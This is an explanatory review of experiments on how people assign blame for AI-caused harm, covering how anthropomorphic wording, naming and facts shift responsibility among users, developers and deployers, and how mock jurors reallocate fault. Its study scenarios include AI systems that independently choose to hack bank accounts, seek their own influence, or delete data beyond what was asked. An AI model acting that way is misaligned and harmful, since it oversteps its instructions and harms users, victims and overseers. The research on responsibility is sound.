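The eye-tracking result is useful because it doesn't depend on what people think a researcher wants to hear. It suggests that the wording affects how people read, not only how they answer questions. But people who read "the chatbot decided" smoothly can still blame the chatbot's maker, and none of the three findings is about the company. Petersen concludes that the wording is riskiest for readers who already tend to anthropomorphize, which conflicts with the earlier Dr. A.I. study, where a questionnaire measuring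 that tendency predicted nothing.

### When the AI has a user

In the Dr. A.I. story, one company both develops and deploys the chatbot, and the patients only ask it for advice. In most professional uses of AI, another person gives the instructions and uses the result. An experiment about art covers that case.

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and promoted it as the work of an algorithm. Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Obvious received all the money, though it had apparently reused, with light changes, code published by a teenager, Robbie Barrat. The sale led Epstein, Levine and colleagues to ask, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), how describing the AI as a creator affects the credit and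 responsibility of the people around it.

Researchers gave 320 people a story with four human roles. A crowd uploads photographs to a website, Timmy writes the image software, Alice is the artist who uses it, and Casey is the curator who picks a picture and takes it to auction. In the AI-as-tool version, the software is called ImageBrush, and it follows simple commands while Alice plans the picture. In the AI-as-actor version, the software is a neural network called SARA that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks", with "minor help" from Alice. For half the participants, the picture sells for $400,000. For the other half, a court imposes a $400,000 fine for breach of copyright. Participants rated the responsibility of the software and each human from 1 to 7, then divided the award or fine among the four humans.

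Epstein and colleagues found that describing the AI as the actor, SARA, rather than as the tool ImageBrush led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and to Timmy, who developed the software, and less to Alice. People also gave Alice a smaller share of the award or fine and Timmy a larger one. The wording had no clear effect on Casey or the crowd. The results were similar whether the outcome was a sale or a fine, which suggests that people reason about credit and fault in similar ways.

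These results are statistically stronger than those from the Dr. A.I. study, and Epstein and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance. Their paper also has mistakes, though they don't change the conclusion. The p-value of .0004 for SARA doesn't match its test statistic, which gives about .005, and the participant counts are off by twenty. A more serious limitation, which Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, is that the AI-as-actor version both describes a different kind of system and uses more humanlike words, so they can't tell which difference changed people's judgments.

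The change in facts may fully explain the result for the artist. "Minor help" means that Alice did less, so anyone who believes the story should give her less credit and less of the fine, however the rest is worded. The change in facts may also explain the result for Timmy, since a person who makes a machine that plans paintings has much more to do with the painting than a person who makes a paintbrush.

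This also partly explains why the developer gains responsibility here and loses it in the Dr. A.I. study. In the art story, responsibility can move from the person who uses the system to the person who built it. Health A.I. is both the builder and the operator. A reader might hold the company more responsible for making something so independent but less responsible for this particular piece of advice, and would have to combine both judgments into one number. Patients who follow bad medical advice also differ from the artist because they never controlled the system, so a more active AI doesn't take any control away from them.

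The measures differ as well. Participants in the art study could not give money to SARA, so any dollar Alice lost or saved had to go to another human, and some of it was likely to reach Timmy. The 1-to-7 ratings are better evidence because they had no such constraint, and Timmy's went up too. Finally, the two studies may mostly agree about developers, if AI-as-actor wording raised the company's responsibility among Petersen and Almor's novices, as the signs in their model suggest.

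Epstein and colleagues also ran a study that always described the AI as an actor, and compared participants by how humanlike they found it. Those who found it more humanlike than most gave it much more responsibility than the others did (4.75 against 3.03 on the 7-point scale). They also gave more to the technologist and the crowd, and no less to the artist. Some of this may be because certain people give high ratings to everyone. But it is hard to reconcile with the common worry that any blame put on an AI is taken off a human.

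For the deleted customer database, the art study suggests that writing "the assistant decided which folders to remove" instead of "the engineer used the assistant to remove folders" would reduce blame for the engineer and increase it for the assistant's developer. The study provides little evidence about the firm that gave the assistant access to the database. The closest equivalent to a deployer in the art story is the curator, whose responsibility did not change detectably.

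### An algorithm called Charles

A company deciding how to talk about its AI may care less about whom people hold responsible for an error than about whether customers stay. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) measured people's opinions of a brand after an error. Most of their eight experiments compared errors by algorithms with errors by employees, but one also tested the effect of making the algorithm sound more like a person.

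The 372 participants read that HMS Investments, an invented company, had lost its customers' money because of an error. The story attributed the error to a financial algorithm program, to a financial algorithm program named Charles, or to a financial manager. Participants then rated the company and decided how much of a possible $5 bonus to give to a hunger charity through it. Srinivasan and Abi treated a smaller donation as a sign of a worse opinion of the company.

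| Who made the error | Opinion of the company (higher is better) | Average donation, out of 500 cents |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 4.25 | 205 |
| An algorithm named Charles | 3.74 | 160 |
| A financial manager | 3.63 | 157 |

Naming the algorithm removed nearly all the leniency that people showed the company when the algorithm was unnamed. All three versions use the same verb phrase, "had committed an error", so the subject of the sentence changed, not the verb.

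This experiment suggests that making an AI seem humanlike does little to protect the company behind it from blame. Srinivasan and Abi explain the result through mind perception, the degree to which people see something as able to plan and act, or to feel. In their account, people hold an algorithm more responsible for its mistakes when it seems able to plan and act, and they then think worse of the company. The algorithm is like an employee in this view. A customer's anger at a bank teller needn't reduce their anger at the bank.

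Another of their experiments, in which 251 people read about a fault in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control, gave some support for this. Participants who saw more of a mind behind the error held its source more responsible, and those who held the source more responsible thought worse of the brand. However, with responsibility held constant, seeing more of a mind went with a better opinion of the brand.

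The explanation is incomplete for Charles. Participants rated the source of the error about as human with the name as without it (4.26 against 4.15 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.84 for the manager), and Srinivasan and Abi did not measure mind perception or responsibility in that experiment. People may simply have been annoyed that the company blamed Charles for losing their savings.

Srinivasan and Abi found a similar penalty when they described an algorithm as one that learns. They had 310 participants read a story about Twitter showing users offensive posts. The story said the site chose posts using employees, algorithms, or machine learning algorithms that "learn from past data and analyses to make their decisions". Participants' opinion of Twitter averaged 4.20 when the story mentioned employees, 4.76 when it mentioned algorithms and 4.21 when it mentioned machine learning algorithms.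 The machine learning description added a fact about the technology as well as humanlike verbs, and people might reasonably think that a company should keep a closer watch on a system that changes itself.

In McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises companies that give a program a name and a personality to watch more carefully for errors and to plan for damage control. This is sensible commercial advice, but it doesn't show that people blame such companies more, because opinion of a brand is different from a judgment of fault. A reader can decide that Dr. A.I. made the mistake, rate the company as somewhat less responsible, and still want to avoid Health A.I. in future.

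### Experiments that found no effect

Two other experiments varied descriptions of AI and found no clear effect on blame.

In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University study, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was a human, an AI presented in humanized language, or an AI presented in mechanical language. The choice between humanized and mechanical language did not significantly affect responsibility or trust. But participants who credited the adviser with deeper human qualities, beyond surface resemblance, tended to blame the platform less. This fits the idea that a humanlike AI protects the company from blame, and fits poorly with Srinivasan and Abi's account. However, the correlation could also arise because people who had already decided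 to blame the adviser saw more of a mind in it.

Hou, Hao, Park and Linzen ran the largest test, published in 2026 as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. In the main comparison, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of real articles, edited to be more or less anthropomorphic, about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. In the more anthropomorphic version, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the less anthropomorphic version, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Similarly, recommendation systems "make predictions" in the first version and are algorithms that "companies use to make predictions" in the second.

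Before and after reading the articles, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible in six short stories about harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The articles' wording made very little difference. The AI's average rank changed by 0.07 or less in each of the four groups.

Hou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of data. With data from both technologies combined, the results favored no effect on the responsibility assigned to the user, the developer or the AI. For large language models alone, the results favored no effect for the developer and were inconclusive for the user and the AI.

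This is good evidence that a few pages of humanlike description don't change how people assign responsibility in unrelated cases. It doesn't test whether the wording of an incident report affects blame for that incident, because every participant read about the harms in the same neutral words. Many of those stories also begin with a person who "uses an AI system", which describes the AI as a tool.

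The ranking task may also have been unable to detect a change. To check that a single session can shift opinions, Hou and colleagues had 97 other people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But their rankings of responsibility hardly moved, and for the user and the developer the data favored no change. Perhaps warnings about catastrophe have no bearing on who is responsible for a wrong answer in someone's homework. A forced ranking of three parties may also be too coarse to register a modest shift, such as an increase from 60 to 70 percent of the blame for a party already ranked first.

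### No test of the verb alone

None of these experiments, including the ones from 2026, isolates the verb. Petersen and Almor changed several verbs, the owner of the data and the word "error". Epstein and colleagues changed what the system could do. Srinivasan and Abi changed a name. Hou and colleagues come closest in their planning, where they distinguish whether a verb belongs to human activity from whether the AI is the agent or the instrument, with an example of each combination: "AI is crafting content", "AI is producing content", and AI "being used to" craft or produce it. But when they edited the articles, they made whichever change read more naturally, and often both, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

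A writer describing the deleted database chooses the verb and the actor separately. Changing "the assistant decided to delete the folder" to "the assistant deleted the folder" removes a mental verb but leaves the assistant as the actor. Changing it to "the engineer deleted the folder using the assistant" makes the engineer the actor. No experiment has compared either edit with the original sentence while keeping the rest of the story the same.

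## Whom do people blame for harm by an AI when the wording stays the same?

The agentive wording in the Super Bowl experiment moved about eight points of blame onto Timberlake. Whether that is a lot depends on how far blame moves when the facts change instead of the words. Several groups of researchers have measured this for AI by changing what an AI, its user or its developer did in a story while keeping the wording roughly the same.

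### Who chose the crime?

The most detailed results come from Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, who ran five experiments with nearly 700 people in the UK and the United States. In most versions of their story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at the invented Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The user, Henry Brown, either orders the AI to make money "by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank" or asks it only to "generate money quickly", in which case the AI chooses hacking by itself. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on blame, on causing the losses and on being able to foresee them. These are the average blame ratings:

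| What happens in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| AI orders the hacking, user carries it out | 87 | 57 | – |
| AI asks for money, user chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | – |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
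| AI chooses hacking, developer skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hacking, AI has two parts | 93 | 48 and 50 | – |
| AI chooses hacking, AI has two parts | 28 | 70 and 79 | – |

Brown's blame score was 37 points lower when the AI chose the crime than when he ordered it, and the AI's was 27 points higher. Both effects were large by the usual convention (d = 1.36 for Brown and 0.86 for the AI). The AI still had a blame score of 47 when it only followed orders, so many people are willing to put some blame on software for obeying.

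Several facts change together in this comparison, so it can't show which of them matters most. A user who orders a bank robbery intends the harm, picks the method and can roughly foresee the result. Under the path model, each of these should raise blame. Participants' ratings of how well Brown could have foreseen the losses fell from about 81 to 42 when he asked only for money. In a first run with 50 people, Carro and Lagnado also sorted the reasons participants gave in their own words. Intent and foresight came up in 26 percent of the answers, autonomy in 20 percent and broken norms in 18 percent.

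Once the AI had chosen the crime, giving it more independence barely changed the blame. In the most extreme version, Brown only tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of paying for a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and starts hacking. Participants gave each party almost the same blame as when Brown had asked for money. A blame rating of 49 seems high for a man who only talked about his plans, and some participants may have used the middle of the scale because they weren't sure. The differences between versions are probably more reliable than the ratings themselves.

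The wording also changed somewhat between versions. When the AI chooses the crime, it "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. Brown is a "malicious user" only in the version where he orders the hacking. Carro and Lagnado had to convey autonomy and intent somehow, but some of the 37 points may be due to these adjectives and mental verbs.

When the human and the AI swapped roles, people blamed the human 20 to 40 points more than the AI for doing the same thing. Choosing to hack the bank earned a person a blame rating of 94 and an AI 74. Carrying out someone else's order earned a person 87 and an AI 47, and even the innocent request for money earned a person 50 and an AI 26. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse, which would make following orders a better excuse for an AI than for a person.

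### Adding a developer, or a second part

In the next experiment, Carro and Lagnado made the AI's developer negligent. When Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. When the AI chose the hacking, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. Participants blamed the developer about as much for inadequate testing as for ignoring test results, even though they thought the developer who had seen the results was much better able to foresee the harm (81 versus 62). This fits the path model, under which someone who has a duty to look for a danger and doesn't is also at fault.

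Adding a developer to the story did not reduce the blame of a user who ordered the crime. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame was 36 with a developer in the story and 50 without one. The AI's blame was 68 with a developer and 74 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brown's lower rating is more striking because in the version with a developer he also leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping, which ought to count against him. Carro and Lagnado's participants readily assigned blame, although many writers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what an autonomous system does.

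Their last experiment changed only how the story described the AI. Participants read that AI agents typically have two parts, a large language model that interprets instructions and plans the steps, and an agentic tool that carries them out. Many AI agents are built roughly like this, so the description mostly adds detail and changes few facts. But when the AI chose the crime, Brown's blame averaged 28 with this description, compared with 50 when the AI was described as undivided. The effect size, calculated from the printed averages, is a d of about 0.67, larger than the effect of agentive wording on blame for Mrs. Smith.

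Carro and Lagnado think people assign each party less responsibility when more parties share it. Their blame ratings don't support this very well, because the AI's two parts averaged about 75, almost the same as the undivided AI, and only Brown's blame went down.

Differences between the groups of participants could explain both drops in Brown's blame. Carro and Lagnado compared the people who read about a developer, or about a two-part AI, with people from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the stories being compared. The later participants were older, about 46 on average compared with 38, and their stories left out Brown's political ambitions. If they were more forgiving of a man who makes a vague request, his blame would have fallen in both experiments whatever the stories added. The comparisons between a person and an AI in the same role have the same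 problem, though those gaps are bigger. The paper's participant counts for the second experiment are also inconsistent, with 159 people recruited but 162 analyzed.

The deleted customer database looks most like the version in which Brown asks for money and the AI picks the method, because the engineer asked for tidy files and the assistant chose which folders to remove. From this alone, readers would probably blame the assistant more than the engineer. If they learned that the developer had skipped its tests, they would probably blame the developer most. None of the five experiments includes a deployer, so they don't measure how much people would blame the firm that connected the assistant to live customer records.

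### Dividing blame and rating it

Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could give everyone 100 or everyone 0. Other researchers make people divide a fixed total among the parties. This difference in method can determine whether blame seems to move from one party to another.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied whether people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas, and divided 100 percent of the responsibility among four parties. On average, the programmer got 40 percent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. Each extra point of mind that participants saw in the AI, on a 7-point scale, went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.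 These are correlations, and people who already wanted to blame an AI may have been quicker to see a mind in it.

Joo then tried to make the AI seem to have a mind. In the second study, 163 people read about an AI that censored important news or put high-status staff first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. Some were told that the vaccine AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favorite movie. For the others, it had no name or personality. Participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some were told that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play guitar. Participants in this study divided 100 percent of the blame among five parties.

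| Party | Rated separately, no personality | Rated separately, with personality | Share of 100%, no personality | Share of 100%, with personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| AI management team | – | – | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

In the second study, participants rated each party's fault separately. They rated every party slightly more at fault when the AI had a personality, though only the AI's increase was statistically significant. In the third study, participants divided a total among the parties, and the AI's share went up while the company's went down. The third study alone suggests that a humanlike AI reduces the blame on the company that made it, while the second suggests, if anything, that people get somewhat harsher on everyone. The second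 result is closer to what Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found for the company whose algorithm was named Charles.

Because the shares must add up to 100, the AI's gain of 4.4 points means the other parties lose a net 4.4 points, even if no participant thinks any better of them. The division can show which of them loses. The company lost 6.3 points, more than the AI gained, and most of the difference went to the programmer.

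The same arithmetic applies to Carro and Lagnado's ratings. When the AI chose the crime and the story had no developer, the AI's blame rating was 74 and Brown's was 50, so the AI's share was 60 percent. In the story with a negligent developer, the AI's rating was 68, but its share of the three parties' combined blame was only 37 percent. A researcher could correctly use the shares to report that the developer took a great deal of blame off the AI, or use the ratings to report that the AI's blame hardly changed.

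There are other reasons to discount Joo's results somewhat. The third study used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would put both p-values near .09. The two experiments also differed in their stories as well as their measures, and only the third study spelled out what the company, the programmer and the management team had each done. Joo also advises caution about results that depend so much on the measure.

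The second study varied the grammar as well as the personality. In the version with a personality, which also mentioned a dog and a favorite movie, "Tay determined the order" of vaccination, wording that presents the AI as an actor. In the other version, the program "was used to determine the order", which presents it as a tool.

Evaluating a claim that some wording "shifts" blame requires knowing how the researchers measured blame. The Super Bowl participants divided 100 percent, so any blame added to Timberlake had to be taken from someone else. The forced ranking that Hou and colleagues used has a similar constraint, because one party can move up only if another moves down. Petersen and Almor used separate ratings, so blame for one party could rise without falling for another. Jurors who apportion fault must divide a fixed total, as do participants in the mock-juror experiment covered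 in the next section. A customer deciding whether to trust a firm again has no such limit and can be angry with everyone involved.

### People and machines that make the same mistake

Research is mixed on whether people blame a machine less than a person for the same mistake, though Carro and Lagnado found that people consistently judged humans more harshly.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) presents cases in which a car with two drivers, one human and one machine, kills a pedestrian. One of them drives while the other monitors and can take over. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was human or machine. When both made a mistake, the first by failing to swerve and the second by failing to step in, participants rated the human's blame 17 points higher than the machine's in one study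 and 13 points higher in another.

The gap appeared because people blamed the machine less when it was paired with a human. A machine that was driving received a blame rating of 57 when its monitor was a person and 68 when its monitor was another machine that behaved identically. In the bank story, adding a second human reduced blame for the first human but didn't change blame for the AI. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the developer in the bank story built the AI, while the person in the car monitored the machine. Awad and colleagues also averaged the ratings of the car with those of the company that made it, so their ratings for the machine partly reflect blame for the manufacturer. Awad also co-wrote two later papers on automated vehicles in which, according to Carro and Lagnado, people blamed the systems more than the humans.

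Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied an emotional reaction, outrage, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first screening gave them low scores. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had done the screening than when a human resources specialist had (61 against 73 out of 100, d = 0.42). Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and the difference in outrage disappeared once the analysis controlled for this. Five replications, which also covered race and age, found effects from 0.26 to 0.80.

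This is a good example of how intent affects people's judgments, since the women lost the same jobs either way. Bigman and colleagues also report that people held the organization less responsible, and were less likely to find it legally liable, when an algorithm discriminated. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports the opposite difference in perceived sexism across four studies with 1,252 people. The poster's abstract doesn't explain the reversal, so the safest reading for now is that people can see an algorithm either as neutral or as carrying its makers' prejudices.

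The label "AI" can matter even for a device that only gives warnings. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) described a driver whose AI assistant either spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. After a crash, participants held the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale (d = 0.54) when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and held the assistant 47 points more responsible (d = 0.95), even though they agreed that it was a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

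In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label and described an ordinary warning device. Participants did not rate the device as more responsible when it was active. They conclude that responsibility is shared only with AI, but the driver's rating still fell by 17 points (the 95 percent interval excludes zero), so the result is clearer for the device than for the driver. Calling the same warning system an "AI assistant" seems to make it a candidate for blame, although here too the two groups came from separate experiments.

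The voice result also seems to conflict with older work on robots. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. In another, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that did not, even when the autonomous behavior was unrelated to the task. A dashboard voice may not be humanlike enough to have the same effect.

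Using an AI seems to do little to reduce the blame people get for harmful text they publish under their own name. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the UK, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who skims a blog post full of harmful disinformation and publishes it. In different versions of the story, Robin wrote the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. American and Chinese participants blamed Robin about equally whether or not a model had written the post. British participants blamed Robin more for using one, by 11 points for the standard model and 13 for the personalized one (d = 0.67 and 0.78).

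The kind of model Robin used hardly affected blame, probably because Robin is equally careless in every harmful version. Only the Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalized model, by 5 points, and that difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues adjusted for factors such as experience with language models. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Using a model had a larger effect on credit, since Robin got 12 to 25 points less credit for a useful post with the standard model than without one.

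### Facts against words

The table below puts these effects next to those of wording, with every d as a size only, whichever direction blame moved.

| What changed | Judgment | Study | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the crime, user or AI | Blame on the user | Carro and Lagnado | 1.36 |
| Who chose the crime, user or AI | Blame on the AI | Carro and Lagnado | 0.86 |
| Whether the one who chose to hack was a person or an AI | Blame on the hacker | Carro and Lagnado | 0.94 |
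| Whether the car's AI assistant was active | Driver's responsibility for a crash | Longin and colleagues | 0.54 |
| Whether a person or an algorithm discriminated | Outrage | Bigman and colleagues | 0.42 |
| Whether the AI had a name and personality | AI's share of responsibility | Joo | 0.35 |
| "She toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled" | Blame on Mrs. Smith, in English | Fausey and Boroditsky | 0.53 |
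| The same two wordings | Blame on Mrs. Smith, in Croatian | Tonković and colleagues | 0.18 |

The agentive verb had well under half the effect of changing who chose the crime, even in the story that suits it best. It had about the same effect as an active AI assistant in a crashed car. The wording effects in the table also come from a story about a person. In Petersen and Almor's test with an AI, the wording moved the company's average by only about three points out of 100.

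An effect size depends on how extreme a contrast the researchers chose, and ordering a bank robbery is very different from asking for some quick money. Smaller changes to the facts affected blame less than the change of verb in the Mrs. Smith example. Giving the AI its own goal as well as its own method barely changed blame (d = 0.01), and whether the developer ignored its tests or skipped them made a difference of 0.15. The table therefore doesn't support a general rule that facts affect blame more than wording does. It does suggest that the most influential fact is who chose the harmful act.

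Outside an experiment, readers learn from the writer's wording whether an AI acted on its own or followed an instruction. "The assistant decided on its own to delete the folder" gives them much the same information that "took the initiative" gave Carro and Lagnado's participants, and "the engineer told the assistant to delete the folder" gives them the opposite. If the writer is wrong, or is guessing in the first hours, the sentence could shift blame about as much as it would if it were true, which is much more than a change from "toppled the candle" to "the candle toppled" would.

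## Where does blame placed on an AI go when someone has to pay?

Readers can blame a coding assistant, but a jury dividing up fault can't assign it a share because it is not a legal person. If jurors think the assistant was 40 percent to blame for deleting the customer database, they have to leave out that 40 percent or assign it to someone else.

Real verdicts don't show where the points go, because the AI never appears on the form. Nguyen and colleagues got around this by asking their 199 mock jurors to divide the fault twice, first with the AI on the list and then without it. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, all involving an AI called GenAIZ and a loss of $100,000:

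- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them with GenAIZ, and shares them on a forum. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband and collects a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gets a diet plan from GenAIZ for a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition he has never mentioned, and the fasting puts him in the hospital.
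- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to GenAIZ for feedback. GenAIZ learns from users' uploads by default, strangers get long excerpts out of it, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website. It frees up space by deleting old order data from a server he shares with an electronics store, and most of the data turns out to be the store's.

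Z Inc. both develops and deploys GenAIZ, and Nguyen and colleagues call it the deployer. Participants first learned three simplified legal tests of fault: whether the party was careless, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. They then divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. After that, the researchers told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and had them divide the 100 percent again among the other three, with their earlier answers in front of them.

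In the first round, 36 percent of the mock jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The AI received some fault in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts, or about a quarter. The share was 40 percent for the manuscript and 37 percent for the lost data, but only 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the diet. Carro and Lagnado's participants were much more willing to blame an AI, but they were rating a bank robbery, had no lesson in law beforehand and did not have to divide a fixed total of blame.

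### Three jurors and fifteen points

Three participants gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first round, assigning 10 percent to the novelist, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the editor who uploaded the book, and 15 to the AI. In the second round, one gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another divided them among the three parties in proportion to their first-round shares, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The third raised the novelist from 10 to 25 and the editor from 35 to 45, but lowered the deployer from 40 to 30.

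The table also shows what the novelist would recover under a common American rule. The rule reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault, and each defendant owes only its own share.

| Who takes the AI's 15 points | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim recovers if both defendants can pay | Victim recovers if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer takes them all | 10 | 55 | 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
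| All three, in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| The third juror's answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when a juror first puts blame on the AI and then moves it to the victim or user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways. V, D and U are the victim's, deployer's and user's shares of the blame, with a 1 or 2 for the round, and *a* is the AI's share in the first round.

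Absolute leakage is how many points the victim and user gained between them:

(V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = (D₁ + *a*) − D₂

The right-hand side calculates the same number as the blame the deployer would have received if it had absorbed all the AI's blame, minus the blame it actually received. For the third juror this is (40 + 15) − 30, or 25 points. For the juror who spread the points it is 55 − 47, or 8.

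Proportional leakage is how far the victim and user ended up above their old shares scaled up to fill the gap. A share is scaled up by multiplying it by 100 and dividing by (100 − *a*), so the novelist's 10 becomes 1,000 ÷ 85, or 11.8:

(V₂ − 100V₁ ÷ (100 − *a*)) + (U₂ − 100U₁ ÷ (100 − *a*)) = 100D₁ ÷ (100 − *a*) − D₂

The third juror's proportional leakage is 47 − 30, or about 17 points. The juror who spread the points has none.

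Of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI, 71 (73 percent) showed absolute leakage. The leaked blame went to the victim alone in 23 verdicts, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage appeared in 26 (27 percent) of the 95 verdicts where the formula works. Nguyen and colleagues ignored gains of no more than a point or a tenth of the AI's share, so rounding doesn't explain these counts.

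The 73 percent figure is based on the assumption that all the AI's blame should pass to the deployer, so a juror who rescales everybody's share counts as leaking. Nguyen and colleagues use this benchmark without committing to it. The 27 percent figure depends on weaker assumptions, and American courts generally rescale in proportion when one of several wrongdoers can't pay. Both percentages leave out the jurors who never blamed the AI. As shares of all 389 verdicts, the figures are 18 and 7 percent.

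The study also had no comparison group that saw only the three human parties from the start. Such a group might have given the same answers, which would mean that the chance to blame the AI made no lasting difference. Judging by the printed percentages, about 25 of the 97 verdicts come from the kidnapping and diet stories, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that Z Inc. did nothing to cause the harm. A juror who moves points from the AI to the fan or the friend in those stories may just be following the facts.

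In some states, shifting even a little of the AI's blame to the victim can greatly reduce what the victim recovers. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing, so a juror who moves two of the AI's points to a blameless victim wipes out that victim's recovery. Joint and several liability instead helps the victim, who can collect the full amount owed from any one defendant at fault, so the last column of the table would match the one before it. Some states apply this only to a defendant with more than half the fault. In the example, the deployer has that much only if it is assigned the AI's points.

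Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors change their findings when they know how those findings affect payment. In a third round, participants learned the payment rules and watched a calculator update as they typed. Two-thirds of them had a rule with a sharp cutoff. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 in the group without one. Across all four rules combined, findings shifted slightly in the victim's favor (3.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect. The few jurors who crossed the cutoff tended to explain the change with new facts. One raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, the figure at which it would owe everything, by assuming without any basis in the story that Z Inc. had given the editor reason to think the manuscript was safe.

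Based on this evidence, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user with no money, but it would not help in the 23 verdicts where blame shifted only to the victim. The researchers acknowledge that it would be hardest on small companies.

### The nearest human

Leakage to the user resembles a pattern that Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found in accidents with older machines. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and ran it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because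 of misleading instruments, and the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Early headlines still blamed "human error", and an Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Case studies like this don't show how often the pattern occurs, but the mock jurors' verdicts give a rough frequency for AI, since the user gained more than a proportional share in 16 of 95. The engineer who asked for tidier files would be in the same position as the operators if the assistant ran its command without displaying it.

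### Human-likeness and verbs

People who object to humanlike language about AI often reason that it makes an AI seem human, so readers blame the AI and the company avoids responsibility. Wasserziehr's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* similarly argues that treating AI as a moral agent helps its creators dodge responsibility. The mock juror results give little support to the middle step, in which readers blame the AI.

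At the end of the study, participants rated how far the AI systems they personally use can plan, control themselves, feel pain and feel pleasure. These ratings were barely related to how much fault they had given GenAIZ. The rank correlation (rho, from −1 to 1) was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure. Both 95 percent intervals include zero and end below 0.30, so a moderate link is unlikely, at least with these measures.

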